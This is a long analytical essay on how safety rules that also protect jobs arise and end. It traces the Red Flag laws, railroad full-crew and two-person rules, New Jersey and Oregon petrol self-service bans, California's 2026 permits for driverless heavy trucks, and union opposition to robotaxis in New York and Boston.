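The Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878 dropped the national requirement for a flag and let the person walking ahead of the locomotive come as close as twenty yards. It still required the walker, kept the low speed limits, and allowed counties to charge for licences, which addressed the complaint about repairs. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* corrects the common belief that the flag requirement lasted until 1896, though some counties did go on demanding a flag through their own by-laws.

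By 1896, French and German engineers had built light motor cars, but British law treated them like fourteen-ton engines. According to Hansard, the minister who introduced that year's reform in the Lords said the courts had applied the rules even to a motor tricycle, which legally needed three attendants. He also said one of the three carried a flag, although Parliament had dropped that requirement 18 years earlier. Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge in the Commons, said the law had left England far behind other countries, Hansard records. Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from the walker, the crew of three and the old speed limits.

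Harry Lawson, who lobbied for this exemption, also stood to profit from it. He had bought the British rights to Daimler's engine patents in 1895 and could make little money from them while a man had to walk in front of each car. The exemption was still sensible, because the reasons given in 1865 hardly applied to a light car, which did not fill a lane or give off steam and smoke.

### Full-crew laws for American trains

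In 1907 Arkansas required a crew of six on freight trains of 25 cars or more: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. Railroad unions campaigned for these *full-crew laws* in many states. Brakemen had climbed along the tops of the cars to turn the brakes by hand, a job that killed and injured many of them. Automatic couplers and air brakes were already replacing the most dangerous parts of their work. The Arkansas legislators knew this, because their law required the full crew even on trains with modern couplers and brakes.

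The railroads called this *featherbedding*, employing workers with nothing useful to do, and sued. The Supreme Court upheld the Arkansas law in 1911, and upheld it or a companion law for switching yards in 1916 and 1931. The argument became sharper when diesel locomotives replaced steam, since a fireman's main job had been to tend the fire. The unions answered that he still served as a second lookout. In 1963 Congress sent the national dispute to arbitrators, who let the railroads phase out most firemen on freight trains. In 1966 the Supreme Court decided that this had not overridden the Arkansas laws.

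The last challenge reached the Supreme Court in 1968. A trial judge had found that the Arkansas laws had no substantial effect on safety and cost the railroads a lot of money. The Court reversed, holding that the evidence conflicted and that legislators, not judges, should weigh money against lives. The railroads also complained that an exemption for lines shorter than fifty miles covered every railroad that ran only within Arkansas. Such an exemption might reflect lighter traffic on short lines or political influence in the state legislature. The Court was not persuaded that it discriminated against interstate railroads.

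The decision settled who gets to judge the evidence, but not whether a third brakeman ever prevented an accident. Full-crew laws declined anyway. California's voters had already repealed theirs in 1964, after a campaign by the railroads, and elsewhere railroads and unions negotiated smaller crews. The average train had about five crew members in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), which upheld the current federal rule.

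### The federal two-person rule

Today a freight train usually has an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some railroads have begun to run trains with only an engineer. In July 2013 an engineer working alone parked a train carrying crude oil for the night without setting enough hand brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where the oil exploded and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster.

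The following month, the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad safety in the United States, asked an advisory committee to study crew size. The committee's working group had not reached agreement by its 2014 deadline. In 2016 the agency proposed a general minimum of two crew members. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, it withdrew the proposal and said its accident data did not establish that one-person operations were less safe. It also declared that its decision preempted state laws on crew size, so states could not require a second person either.

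A federal appeals court struck down the withdrawal in 2021. The court objected that the agency had proposed a minimum crew of two and ended up with something close to a maximum of one, according to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size*. The judges also faulted the agency for not addressing the safety concerns most commenters raised, and for giving no safety or economic reason to override the states.

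The Biden administration proposed a rule in 2022 and finalized it in April 2024. It requires two people on most trains, with several exceptions. The largest railroads may run a train with one person if the agency agrees, after a detailed risk assessment and sixty days of public comment, that this would be at least as safe as using two. They must then report safety data every year. Smaller railroads that don't carry hazardous materials need only notify the agency and adopt some operating rules. The rule therefore requires oversight as well as human presence. It is looser than the 2022 draft, which would have banned one-person crews on trains with hazardous cargo.

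One exception does more for established operators than for safety. A small railroad that had already run one-person trains for two years may keep doing so, even with hazardous cargo, after giving notice. A similar railroad that wants to start hauling the same cargo with one person must seek approval. The established railroad has a record the agency could examine, but the rule does not require that record to be good.

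### What the accident data could show

In 2019 the agency cited the lack of data showing harm as a reason not to regulate. By 2024 it treated the same lack of data as a reason for caution, and put the burden of proof on any large railroad that wanted to drop the second crew member.

Accident data were never likely to settle whether one-person trains are less safe, because few American trains run with one person. Suppose, using invented figures, that two-person trains have three serious accidents per million miles and one-person trains have 50 percent more. Over two million miles, one-person trains would have about nine accidents and two-person trains about six. But even if both were equally safe, chance alone would produce nine or more accidents about 15 percent of the time, so a statistician could not tell from nine accidents whether one-person trains were more dangerous. The same problem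 arises with real figures, because serious accidents are rare and a small number of trains cannot reveal a moderate difference in risk.

In 2024 the agency relied instead on reasoning about what the second person does. It argued that only a second crew member can effectively do some jobs, such as securing a train with hand brakes, and that this person can also notice the engineer's mistakes or take over if the engineer falls ill. The agency cited research on the mental demands of the work and first-hand accounts of close calls. It also noted that some trains had grown to nearly three miles long and that the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022.

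The last figure is weak evidence because nearly all the trains in those statistics had two people aboard. The rise shows that railroading became riskier with a full crew, but it is little guide to what would happen with a smaller one. The 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, which released toxic vinyl chloride and put heavy pressure on regulators, is weak evidence for the same reason. That train carried an engineer, a conductor and a trainee, and an overheated wheel bearing caused the accident. The argument from hand brakes is much better, and Lac-Mégantic illustrates it well, though a second person might also have set too few.

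### Unions, railroads and the ruling of 2026

The unions were open about their interest. SMART-TD, which represents conductors and other train workers, said that the 2024 rule "solidifies the role of freight conductors in this country", according to the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions. Its president praised the rule as good for both safety and the workforce. The other large union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), also supports the rule. Its position is slightly more persuasive because most engineers would keep their jobs on one-person trains, though they have a different interest, which is to avoid working alone.

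More than 98.5 percent of some 13,500 public comments supported the proposal, but anyone can send a comment, and a union can ask its members to. The railroads were few in number and had a lot of money at stake.

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule in court. They argued that the agency may issue only rules that are necessary for safety and had no data to show that this one was. They also said that it had ignored the wages they would have saved by switching to one-person crews. With that second argument the companies, too, admitted an interest, since they were asking the court to count the wages of workers they hoped to do without. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected every argument by two votes to one. It held that an agency does not need hard statistics if its reasoning is sound. It discounted the wage costs partly because the agency might still approve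 one-person crews, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explained. The dissenting judge took issue with the agency's research and other evidence, radio station WDEZ reported.

Critics treated the unions' motive as a reason to doubt the safety case, as critics of such rules often do. *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, from the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and supported the railroads in court, said that the agency had issued the rule "under the guise of safety". It added that one-person crews had been operating safely, but the same thin data support that claim no better than the opposite one.

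The rule remains in force in late 2026. The first Trump administration had withdrawn the rule's predecessor, but the second defended the rule in court, and BLET publicly thanked the president's officials for defending it. The evidence on crew size changed little between 2016 and 2026. The change was mostly political, and in 2026 the unions had support from both parties.

### Who may pump petrol

Irving Reingold opened a self-service petrol station in Hackensack, New Jersey, in the late 1940s. By the usual account, he charged 18.9 cents a gallon when other stations charged 21.9, and drivers queued for blocks. Monmouth Magazine's *The Pumping Predicament* describes his competitors' response as thuggish. Reportedly, someone shot at the station and Reingold installed bulletproof glass. The station owners' association then turned to the legislature, which banned self-service in 1949. The state's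 highest court upheld the ban two years later.

The stated reason was fire. New Jersey's statute still cites the danger of customers who smoke or leave their engines running while they fill the tank, along with toxic fumes, crime and falls. Fire was a reasonable worry with the pumps of 1949, and not only in New Jersey. In 1968, 23 states banned self-service, according to *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000). Rival station owners may have asked for the law in other states too, but the evidence that fire was a pretext is unusually strong in New Jersey because the ban followed so closely on one man's price cut.

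Less is known about who wanted Oregon's 1951 ban on self-service petrol. In the statute, legislators listed the risks of fire and of slipping on wet ground, but also the claim that self-service adds to unemployment, particularly among young people. Few safety rules with a second purpose state it in the law itself.

Safer pumps and payment by credit card made self-service practical, and other states began to drop their bans. By 1992 close to 80 percent of petrol in the country was self-service, and only New Jersey and Oregon still forbade it. Dozens of states had by then tested the argument that self-service was a fire hazard. If customers had been causing many fires, at least some of those states would have had good reason to bring back attendants.

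The effect of the bans on prices has been harder to see than their effect on jobs. Defenders of Oregon's ban sometimes mentioned that the state's petrol was often cheaper than its neighbours', but prices also depend on taxes and supply, as the state's economists warned in the Oregon Office of Economic Analysis' *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (2012). They calculated that at Washington state's staffing rate Oregon would have had 7,403 petrol station employees instead of 9,810, about a quarter fewer. They expected prices to fall by only a few cents a gallon.

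Later research supports them. Johnson and Romeo compared the two states with predictions of what would have happened without the bans. They found that the bans had slowed the spread of stations with convenience stores and cost drivers a few cents a gallon. A better test came in 2018, when Oregon allowed self-service in counties with fewer than 40,000 people and kept the ban elsewhere. *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices* (Melo, 2024) uses this change to separate the ban's effect from other influences on prices, and estimates that self-service lowered prices by 4.4 cents a gallon.

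A driver who buys 500 gallons a year would save $22, which is too little to write to a legislator about. Oregon's drivers buy roughly 1.5 billion gallons a year, so at Melo's figure a statewide ban would cost them about $66 million. Divided among the 2,407 extra jobs, that is about $27,000 a job, not far from what a petrol attendant might earn in a year. This calculation is rough, because it applies an estimate from small rural counties to the whole state, but it suggests that most of the extra money went on attendants' wages and little was left as profit for station owners. Drivers also got a service for the money, since they didn't have to stand in the rain to fill their own tanks.

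Oregon ended its ban in 2023, though stations in the more populous counties may make no more than half of their pumps self-service. The fire risk had not recently changed, but station owners could not find enough attendants after the pandemic, and their trade association asked for the repeal. New Jersey's owners had the same trouble and backed a similar bill in 2022, but it failed. By then New Jersey's ban had supporters with no connection to the price war of 1949. In a Rutgers-Eagleton poll that year, 73 percent of residents preferred to have an attendant fill the tank. Econlife's *Full Service Gasoline Stations* (2026), written by a New Jersey resident, expresses the same preference.

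New Jersey is the only US state that still bans self-service petrol. Worldwide, though, most people live in countries that forbid it, including China, India and Brazil, according to the Cato Institute's *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices*.

### What changed first

| Rule | First change | Who then pushed against the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag | Horses got used to engines | Engine makers and farmers | Dropped in 1878 |
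| Walker ahead of light vehicles | Technology: the motor car | Would-be car makers | Ended in 1896 |
| State full-crew laws | Technology: air brakes, then diesel engines | Railroads | Survived in court, then declined |
| Federal two-person rule | Politics: a new administration in 2021 | Railroads | In force |
| Oregon petrol ban | Technology: safer pumps | Station owners short of staff | Mostly ended in 2023 |
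| New Jersey petrol ban | Technology: safer pumps | Station owners short of staff | In force |

New safety evidence rarely ended a rule by itself. The case against Oregon's ban was about as strong in 1992 as in 2023, but the law barely changed in those 31 years. The legislature finally acted because station owners, who had the most to gain from doing without attendants and the best access to lawmakers, no longer wanted to employ them. The red flag rule comes closest to being an exception, since Parliament heard evidence about horses, but it also heard from farmers who by then depended on the engines.

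A rule's age is therefore poor evidence of whether it works. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol probably survives because people like the service and hardly notice the cost. Repeal is not much better evidence, because a person walking ahead may have been useful in front of a fourteen-ton engine in 1865 but not in front of a tricycle in 1896.

Unlike the other rules, the federal train rule lets the agency lift the requirement for one railroad at a time, based on evidence and without a vote in Congress. But a large railroad needs evidence about one-person trains to get approval, and it mostly can't run such trains to collect that evidence until it has approval. The small railroads that already use one-person crews could supply some of it. They have to give the agency notice and information, but only railroads that need special approval have to report safety data every year.

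## California's ban on driverless heavy trucks

Until April 2026, companies could not apply for permission to test self-driving heavy trucks in California, whereas American railroads can at least apply to run one-person trains. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had permitted driverless cars since 2018, but its rules excluded any autonomous vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more, even with a trained driver at the wheel. The exclusion covered vehicles from large delivery vans to 80,000-pound tractor-trailers. The DMV's reason was that a heavier vehicle can do much more damage in a collision.

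By 2024 California was the only state that still actively prohibited driverless heavy trucks. The ban lasted partly because unions kept objecting that the trucks would displace drivers, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). The DMV had adopted the rule for safety, and that reason still applied, but the rule had also come to protect jobs.

### Two vetoes and a shelved bill

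The DMV had been lobbied for years to permit heavier vehicles, and in January 2023 it held a public workshop on lifting the ban. The Teamsters wanted the legislature to act first. They sponsored Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a human safety operator in heavy autonomous trucks for at least five years, and highway safety groups also backed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The Assembly passed it 69 to 4 and the Senate 36 to 2, Trucking Dive reported.

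Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 316 in September 2023. In *AB 316 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2023), he called the bill "unnecessary" because the DMV already had the power to regulate these trucks. He also promised to have the state's labour agency study how to soften the effect on jobs.

Both houses had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but the legislature has not overridden one in more than forty years. Legislators face the local pressure from truckers that Ford described to Peltzman's committee, while a governor also has to consider the technology industry and the state's reputation with investors.

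The bill was in one way milder than the ban already in force, since it would have allowed autonomous trucks with a person on board. The dispute was over who would decide when the trucks could run without that person. When a nearly identical bill arrived the next year, staff of the state Assembly's transport committee asked whether lawmakers should trust the DMV with that decision or keep a say in it themselves (California Assembly Committee on Transportation, *AB 2286*, 2024).

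Assembly Bill 2286 would have required the DMV to report by 2030, or five years after testing began if that was later, on how autonomous heavy trucks affected safety and employment. Under the April 2024 version, the DMV could not have allowed commercial service without an operator until at least a year after a legislative hearing on the report, and only if the legislature and the governor both expressly agreed. The restriction had no sunset clause, so it would have continued until lawmakers ended it. Because the report would have covered jobs as well as safety, even an excellent safety record might not have been enough to persuade them.

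Newsom vetoed this bill too, in September 2024. In his message, which the state's air regulator, CARB, has published in full, he noted that 35 other jurisdictions had authorised testing. He called the choice between protecting workers and encouraging technology a "false binary" and wrote, "We reject that one aim must yield to the other". He said the bill's supporters had not accepted several rounds of amendments that his office had offered.

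Assembly Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who wrote both earlier bills, tried a different approach in 2025. Assembly Bill 33 would have banned driverless deliveries to homes and to businesses that would use or sell the goods, with fines of $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for each later one. It was narrower than the earlier bills because it let driverless trucks run between depots, but broader because it covered small delivery vehicles that the DMV already allowed, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 33* (2025). The Assembly passed it 57 to 7. On September 9, 2025, before the full Senate voted, a senator had it moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025), and it was still there in mid-2026.

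### The permit path of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV lifted the ban. A company must now test its trucks with a safety driver behind the wheel, and then with nobody on board, before it may apply to haul freight commercially. Each testing stage requires 500,000 miles, compared with 50,000 for a car, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

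A company needs a million miles in total, but only 100,000 miles of each of the two stages have to be in California. The other 800,000 can come from other states, mainly Texas and its neighbours, where autonomous trucks already run.

A million test miles cannot show that a truck is safe. Road crashes kill about one American per 100 million miles driven, so a million test miles at that rate would produce 0.01 deaths. A system ten times as dangerous would still have about a 90 percent chance of completing them without a death. To show with 95 percent confidence that its trucks were no deadlier than average, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. California is the only state to require a set number of test miles. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the state did so despite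 research making the same point.

The miles are more useful for finding faults. A fault that appears on average once in 100,000 miles has a better than 99 percent chance of appearing in 500,000. If only California conditions trigger the fault, such as a mountain descent or the traffic around the Port of Oakland, the chance of it appearing in 100,000 miles in the state is only about 63 percent.

The mileage rule also favours larger developers over start-ups. Twenty trucks that each cover 500 miles a day would finish a stage in 50 days, while a start-up with two trucks would need 500 days. Companies that already have fleets in Texas can do most of the driving there. No evidence suggests that the larger developers asked for this advantage, but a safety rule can shield established companies as well as unions.

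The more demanding requirement may be the *safety case*, a document in which the company argues, with evidence, that its trucks are safe to operate. Covington, another law firm, reports that the safety case must address at least 14 areas, and that the DMV will judge its substance and may bring in outside experts. Before granting a commercial permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the trucks pose no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. California has in effect replaced its ban with DMV oversight, and much depends on how strict the DMV is.

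The Assembly committee had reasons to doubt the DMV. Under the old rules, a company seeking a commercial permit certified that its own cars could obey traffic laws. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The DMV did not suspend Cruise's permit until about three weeks later, after it learned that the company had not shown it the whole video. The 2026 rules address part of this criticism by letting the DMV restrict a company's fleet, routes or hours without revoking its permit.

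The final rules are also looser than the DMV's first draft about where heavy trucks can drive. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom praised a proposal to keep them on roads with speed limits of 50 miles an hour or more. The final rules bar them only from local roads with limits of 25 or less, with exceptions for direct routes between places such as depots and ports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rules still exclude hazardous cargo, bulk liquids, oversized loads and household moves.

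### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California sued on August 5, 2026. Days later, the DMV issued its first heavy-truck permits, to the developers Aurora and Kodiak (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Both companies must still keep a safety driver behind the wheel.

The union's suit challenges the DMV's economic analysis, so it does not depend on proving that the trucks are dangerous. California agencies must publish a full economic study of any rule with costs or benefits above $50 million in its first year. The DMV estimated the cost at $5.8 million and did not do the study. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the union estimates direct costs at almost $288 million, or almost $576 million with indirect effects.

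The two sides are probably counting different things. Driving 100,000 test miles in California might cost a company a few hundred thousand dollars, so a low figure for minimum compliance is plausible. The union also counts the depots, trucks, test drivers and technicians that companies would pay for once the market opened, so it is in the odd position of arguing that driverless trucks will bring a great deal of money into the state. The second figure is almost exactly twice the first, which suggests that the union applied a standard multiplier, but the direct costs alone would be enough to require the study.

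The union's stronger complaint is about jobs. The union says the DMV claimed that no jobs would disappear, although developers openly aim to reduce the need for drivers. That claim may hold for the first year, when every test truck carries a driver, but it is hard to believe over ten years. The size of the loss is also uncertain. The union cites more than 200,000 semi-truck drivers, about half the 400,000 jobs that Bonk reported, and neither number comes with a date.

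The union also says that the DMV did not properly consider the danger to other drivers. If it wins, the DMV will most likely have to do its study and may then adopt the same rules again. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026. Xavier Becerra, a candidate in the November 2026 election for governor, promised to reverse the rules, as Teamsters (2026) noted in announcing the suit. A new governor could start that process without the legislature, but the DMV would have to go through another public rulemaking.

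### Safety and jobs in the same sentence

Supporters of an operator requirement have rarely argued on safety grounds alone. Aguiar-Curry wrote of AB 2286 that autonomous trucks could "injure and kill Californians and displace large portions of the workforce". Fortune (2023) reported that after the first veto Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the state's labour federation, accused officials of "trading our safety and jobs for increased corporate profits". AB 33 would have included the importance of preserving jobs in the law's findings, much as Oregon's petrol statute mentions unemployment.

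This made the unions easy to criticize. The R Street Institute described the Teamsters as a union that had long adapted to new technology and was now trying to block it. On that account, the dispute is about technology and jobs, and the safety argument looks like a pretext. But the unions openly cited jobs in their press releases, so "pretext" is the wrong word, though their openness doesn't make their safety claims reliable.

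The industry's formal objections to the bills were mostly about procedure. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 2286 "draconian" because it would have settled the matter before the DMV had published draft rules. This was a fair point in April 2024, but it became weaker after the DMV wrote its rules, when the same argument for waiting would have favoured the union's economic study.

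The Teamsters replied by accusing the other side of pretext. They allege in their complaint that the DMV brought in heavy trucks "under the guise of" amending its rules for cars, in order to serve corporate interests. In 2024 the union's national president, Sean O'Brien, said the draft rules would only enrich Newsom's "friends in Big Tech", according to the Teamsters' *Gavin Newsom Uber Alles* (2024). These charges are no better supported than the one against the unions. The DMV's director openly said that the rules would help the industry grow while also promising greater safety, so the DMV, too, was defending a policy with two purposes.

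The unions also argued that the legislature should decide on such a large change. They had good reason to prefer the legislature, where they had won by 69 to 4, just as the companies had good reason to prefer the DMV.

The positions of groups with no jobs or profits at stake are more informative, and such groups were on both sides. Unions made up 16 of the 22 organisations that the Senate's analysts listed in support of AB 33, but the others included a motorcyclists' group and San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, whose city had dealt with stalled robotaxis. The League of California Cities had backed AB 2286 for the same reason. The National Federation of the Blind of California and the World Blind Union, whose members have the most to gain from vehicles that need no driver, opposed AB 33 alongside Waymo, Tesla, Aurora and Kodiak. Neither the cities' experience nor the blind groups' hopes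 concerned heavy trucks on motorways.

### What the companies stand to gain

The companies and the union are largely fighting over the same money. If a driver costs an employer $80,000 a year in pay and benefits, the 200,000 jobs in the Teamsters' complaint are worth $16 billion a year. Drivers keep that money if the union wins the operator requirement. Otherwise, what remains after paying for equipment and remote staff goes to developers, trucking firms and, through lower freight rates, shoppers.

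Removing the driver saves more than wages. Federal law lets a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour working day, so a truck with one driver stands idle for more than half of each day. A truck without a driver could run for perhaps 20 hours, and its owner could spread the price of the truck over nearly twice as many miles. Requiring an operator who had to obey the same limits would remove much of this benefit, even for a company willing to pay the wages.

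William Hall, who owns a trucking company at the Port of Oakland, told ABC7 that a trucking firm's biggest problem is usually finding drivers, retaining them and keeping them out of accidents (*California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*, 2026). His remark combines safety with the employer's convenience, just as Aguiar-Curry combined safety with jobs.

### How safe are driverless trucks?

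Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. By early 2026 it had reported about 250,000 driverless miles and no collisions that it blamed on its software. For part of that time, an observer sat in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora said the software did all the driving.

Aurora's record of 250,000 miles with no collisions attributed to its software is the best evidence available on trucks, but it is very thin. The committee's analysis of AB 2286 gives a national rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles for all vehicles. At that rate, 250,000 miles would produce about 0.2 injuries, so ordinary drivers would have an 82 percent chance of causing none. A system three times as dangerous would still have a 56 percent chance. Motorways are also safer per mile than other roads, so a clean record on them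 is even less informative. Aurora decided for itself which collisions its software had caused, and it has an interest in the answer.

Robotaxis have covered far more miles than driverless trucks, but mostly at city speeds and in vehicles that can stop much sooner. The Teamsters cite Waymo's troubles as evidence against driverless trucks, saying the dangers "scale up exponentially" with trucks up to 16 times heavier. At the same speed, a truck 16 times heavier carries 16 times the energy, so the increase is proportional to weight, not exponential, though higher speeds add to it. The comparison shows that a crash would be worse, but not that crashes would be more frequent.

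Judging by accident records for ordinary trucks, the benefits of automation may be smaller than its supporters hope. For 63 percent of large trucks in fatal crashes, the event that led to the crash was another vehicle, person, animal or object in the truck's lane or moving into it. Investigators recorded a failing by 32 percent of the truck drivers in fatal crashes, compared with 55 percent of the car drivers. Many fatal crashes would therefore still happen with software that never tired or sped, though quicker braking might prevent some of them. The committee's staff noted that automatic emergency braking could provide much of this benefit with a driver still in the cab.

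None of these figures shows whether an autonomous truck is safer with a person on board, which is the question the bills raised. The committee's analysis cites a 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona, as a reason to doubt the technology, but the Uber test car that killed the pedestrian had a safety operator behind the wheel, who had been looking at a phone. People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never needs them, and the job gets harder as the software improves. An operator may be more useful after something has gone wrong, for instance to put out a tyre fire or guide traffic around a stopped truck.

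Public opinion is much clearer than the evidence. The union cites a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human operator in every self-driving truck. In another poll, by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 85 percent of Americans said driverless trucks worried them, but 61 percent said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless vehicles. Some voters who want an operator may therefore be satisfied with any credible safeguard.

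### Warning triangles

One federal rule came close to requiring a person in every truck, although it wasn't written with automation in mind. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, the driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On a divided highway, they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. Near a bend or hillcrest, the driver must put one up to 500 feet away so that people see it before they see the truck.

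A driverless truck has no one aboard to set out warning triangles, but a company could station crews along the route to do it within the ten minutes allowed. If a crew needs two minutes to get the alert and set out the triangles, it has eight minutes to travel, enough for about eight miles at 60 miles an hour, so the company would need a crew every 16 miles. The 240 miles between Dallas and Houston would take 15 crews on duty at any moment. A company with 500 trucks on the route might afford that, but one with five trucks would do better to hire five drivers.

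In January 2023 Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates interstate trucking, to let them use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead of warning triangles. The agency may grant an exemption only if it is likely to be at least as safe as the rule. The companies reasonably argued that beacons come on at once, whereas triangles may take ten minutes to set out, and that nobody has to walk along a highway to place a beacon. But a triangle 200 feet back gives a driver at 65 miles an hour about two more seconds of warning than a light on the truck, and a driver on the far side of a hill can't see the beacon.

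The agency refused in December 2024 because it did not think the companies had shown that beacons would be as safe. Aurora sued the next month. By October 2025 a new administration was in office and, as with train crews, the politics had changed more than the evidence. The agency gave Aurora a waiver that month, a temporary permission limited by law to three months.

The triangle rule was purely a safety rule when regulators wrote it, since every truck then had a driver and the duty created no jobs. When driverless trucks appeared, people who wanted to keep drivers in cabs gained a reason to defend a requirement they had never asked for. The rule still isn't obsolete, because somebody or something has to warn approaching traffic about a stopped truck.

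### Federal bills that would override the states

In July 2025 Vince Fong, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which would settle both disputes in the companies' favour. It would let highly automated trucks carry interstate freight with nobody on board, override conflicting state laws, and allow cab-mounted beacons in place of warning triangles. Another bill, the SELF-DRIVE Act, would stop states from restricting automated driving systems in interstate commerce if the manufacturer had developed a safety case, according to Sidley's summary.

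The proposals are also relevant to the surface transportation bill, the multi-year law that funds federal highway programmes. The most recent, from 2021, ran until September 30, 2026. Congress must eventually replace or extend such a law, so supporters of preemption have reason to add a clause that might not pass alone. Unions could use the same bill to seek a national requirement for a human operator.

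A compromise might require human supervision but allow it to be remote. This could be reasonable for safety if the supervisors could respond fast enough, but it would do much less for drivers. If one remote supervisor could look after ten trucks, 200,000 driving jobs would become 20,000 supervising jobs, some of which might move abroad. The DMV confirmed to the Assembly committee that California's 2026 rules already accept foreign driving licences for remote staff.

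A broad federal law could preempt operator requirements along with California's mileage minimums and its review of safety cases, which also restrict trucks. Companies that welcomed the April rules would then no longer have to meet their conditions.

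## Robotaxis and required human operators in New York and Boston

The dispute over whether vehicles need a human operator on board also extends to taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel in cities such as Phoenix, San Francisco and Atlanta, but not in New York or Boston, in large part because of opposition from drivers' groups. Unlike driverless trucks, robotaxis now have a crash record long enough to judge their safety.

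### New York's withdrawn plan

New York traffic law requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel, so a company needs special permission to run a car without a driver. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed granting it through robotaxi pilots that municipalities outside New York City could opt into. Each company chosen would have paid a $1 million fee, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). The fee would have been a much greater burden for a start-up than for Alphabet.

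Hochul withdrew the plan on February 19. TTNews' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) reported that her spokesman said it did not have enough support. The timing was odd, because neither house of the legislature had yet published its response to her budget. Even Karines Reyes, an Assembly member who had sponsored a bill to ban robotaxis, said she and her colleagues had not discussed the proposal as a group.

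The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 taxi and ride-hailing drivers, had opposed the plan because robotaxis could replace some of them. Its director, Bhairavi Desai, argued that drivers who lost work upstate would come to the city to look for it. Her argument was openly about jobs and made no safety claim. The Independent Drivers Guild, another drivers' group, gave both kinds of reason, calling robotaxis a threat to "safety, livelihoods, and the local economy". Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, supports the Guild.

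Uber and a group it funds reported about $13.8 million in state lobbying in the first half of 2026, against Waymo's $1.1 million (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). But the group was campaigning to change car insurance law, so the gap in spending is weak evidence that Uber's lobbying defeated the robotaxi plan.

New York City has been even harder for Waymo. The company's city permit to test eight cars with a specialist behind the wheel lapsed on March 31, 2026. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blames the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions for keeping the company out.

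No company had approval to run a driverless service in New York State by September, according to *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026). That month a coalition called A Better Road Forward began campaigning for robotaxis, with a former state motor vehicle commissioner and a former speaker of the city council among its advisers. Waymo confirmed that it was funding the group and said that its members spoke for themselves. Jefferson describes the group as "couched in the language of traffic safety", a charge that companies usually make against unions. Waymo's funding makes the advisers' endorsements weaker evidence, but it doesn't affect whether the crash figures they cite are right.

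### Boston's ordinance and the state bill

The dispute in Boston began with an ordinance proposed in the city council in 2025. It would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, have the city study the effect of robotaxis on drivers' jobs, and create an advisory board with seats for unions. Only the operator requirement is directly connected to safety. The study and the union seats make the ordinance's other purpose, protecting drivers' jobs, about as plain as Oregon's petrol statute made its own.

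No final vote had been reported by early December 2026, and by then the larger decision had moved to the state. Governor Maura Healey's administration had planned to include a provision in an economic development bill that would have served as an operating permit for companies like Waymo. It dropped the provision in the spring, after her economic development secretary met labour leaders, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the Boston Globe. Representatives of the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers, were among them. Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". In October drivers' unions rallied in neighbouring Cambridge, where several groups told the city's Transportation Committee about economic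 and safety risks, according to *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026).

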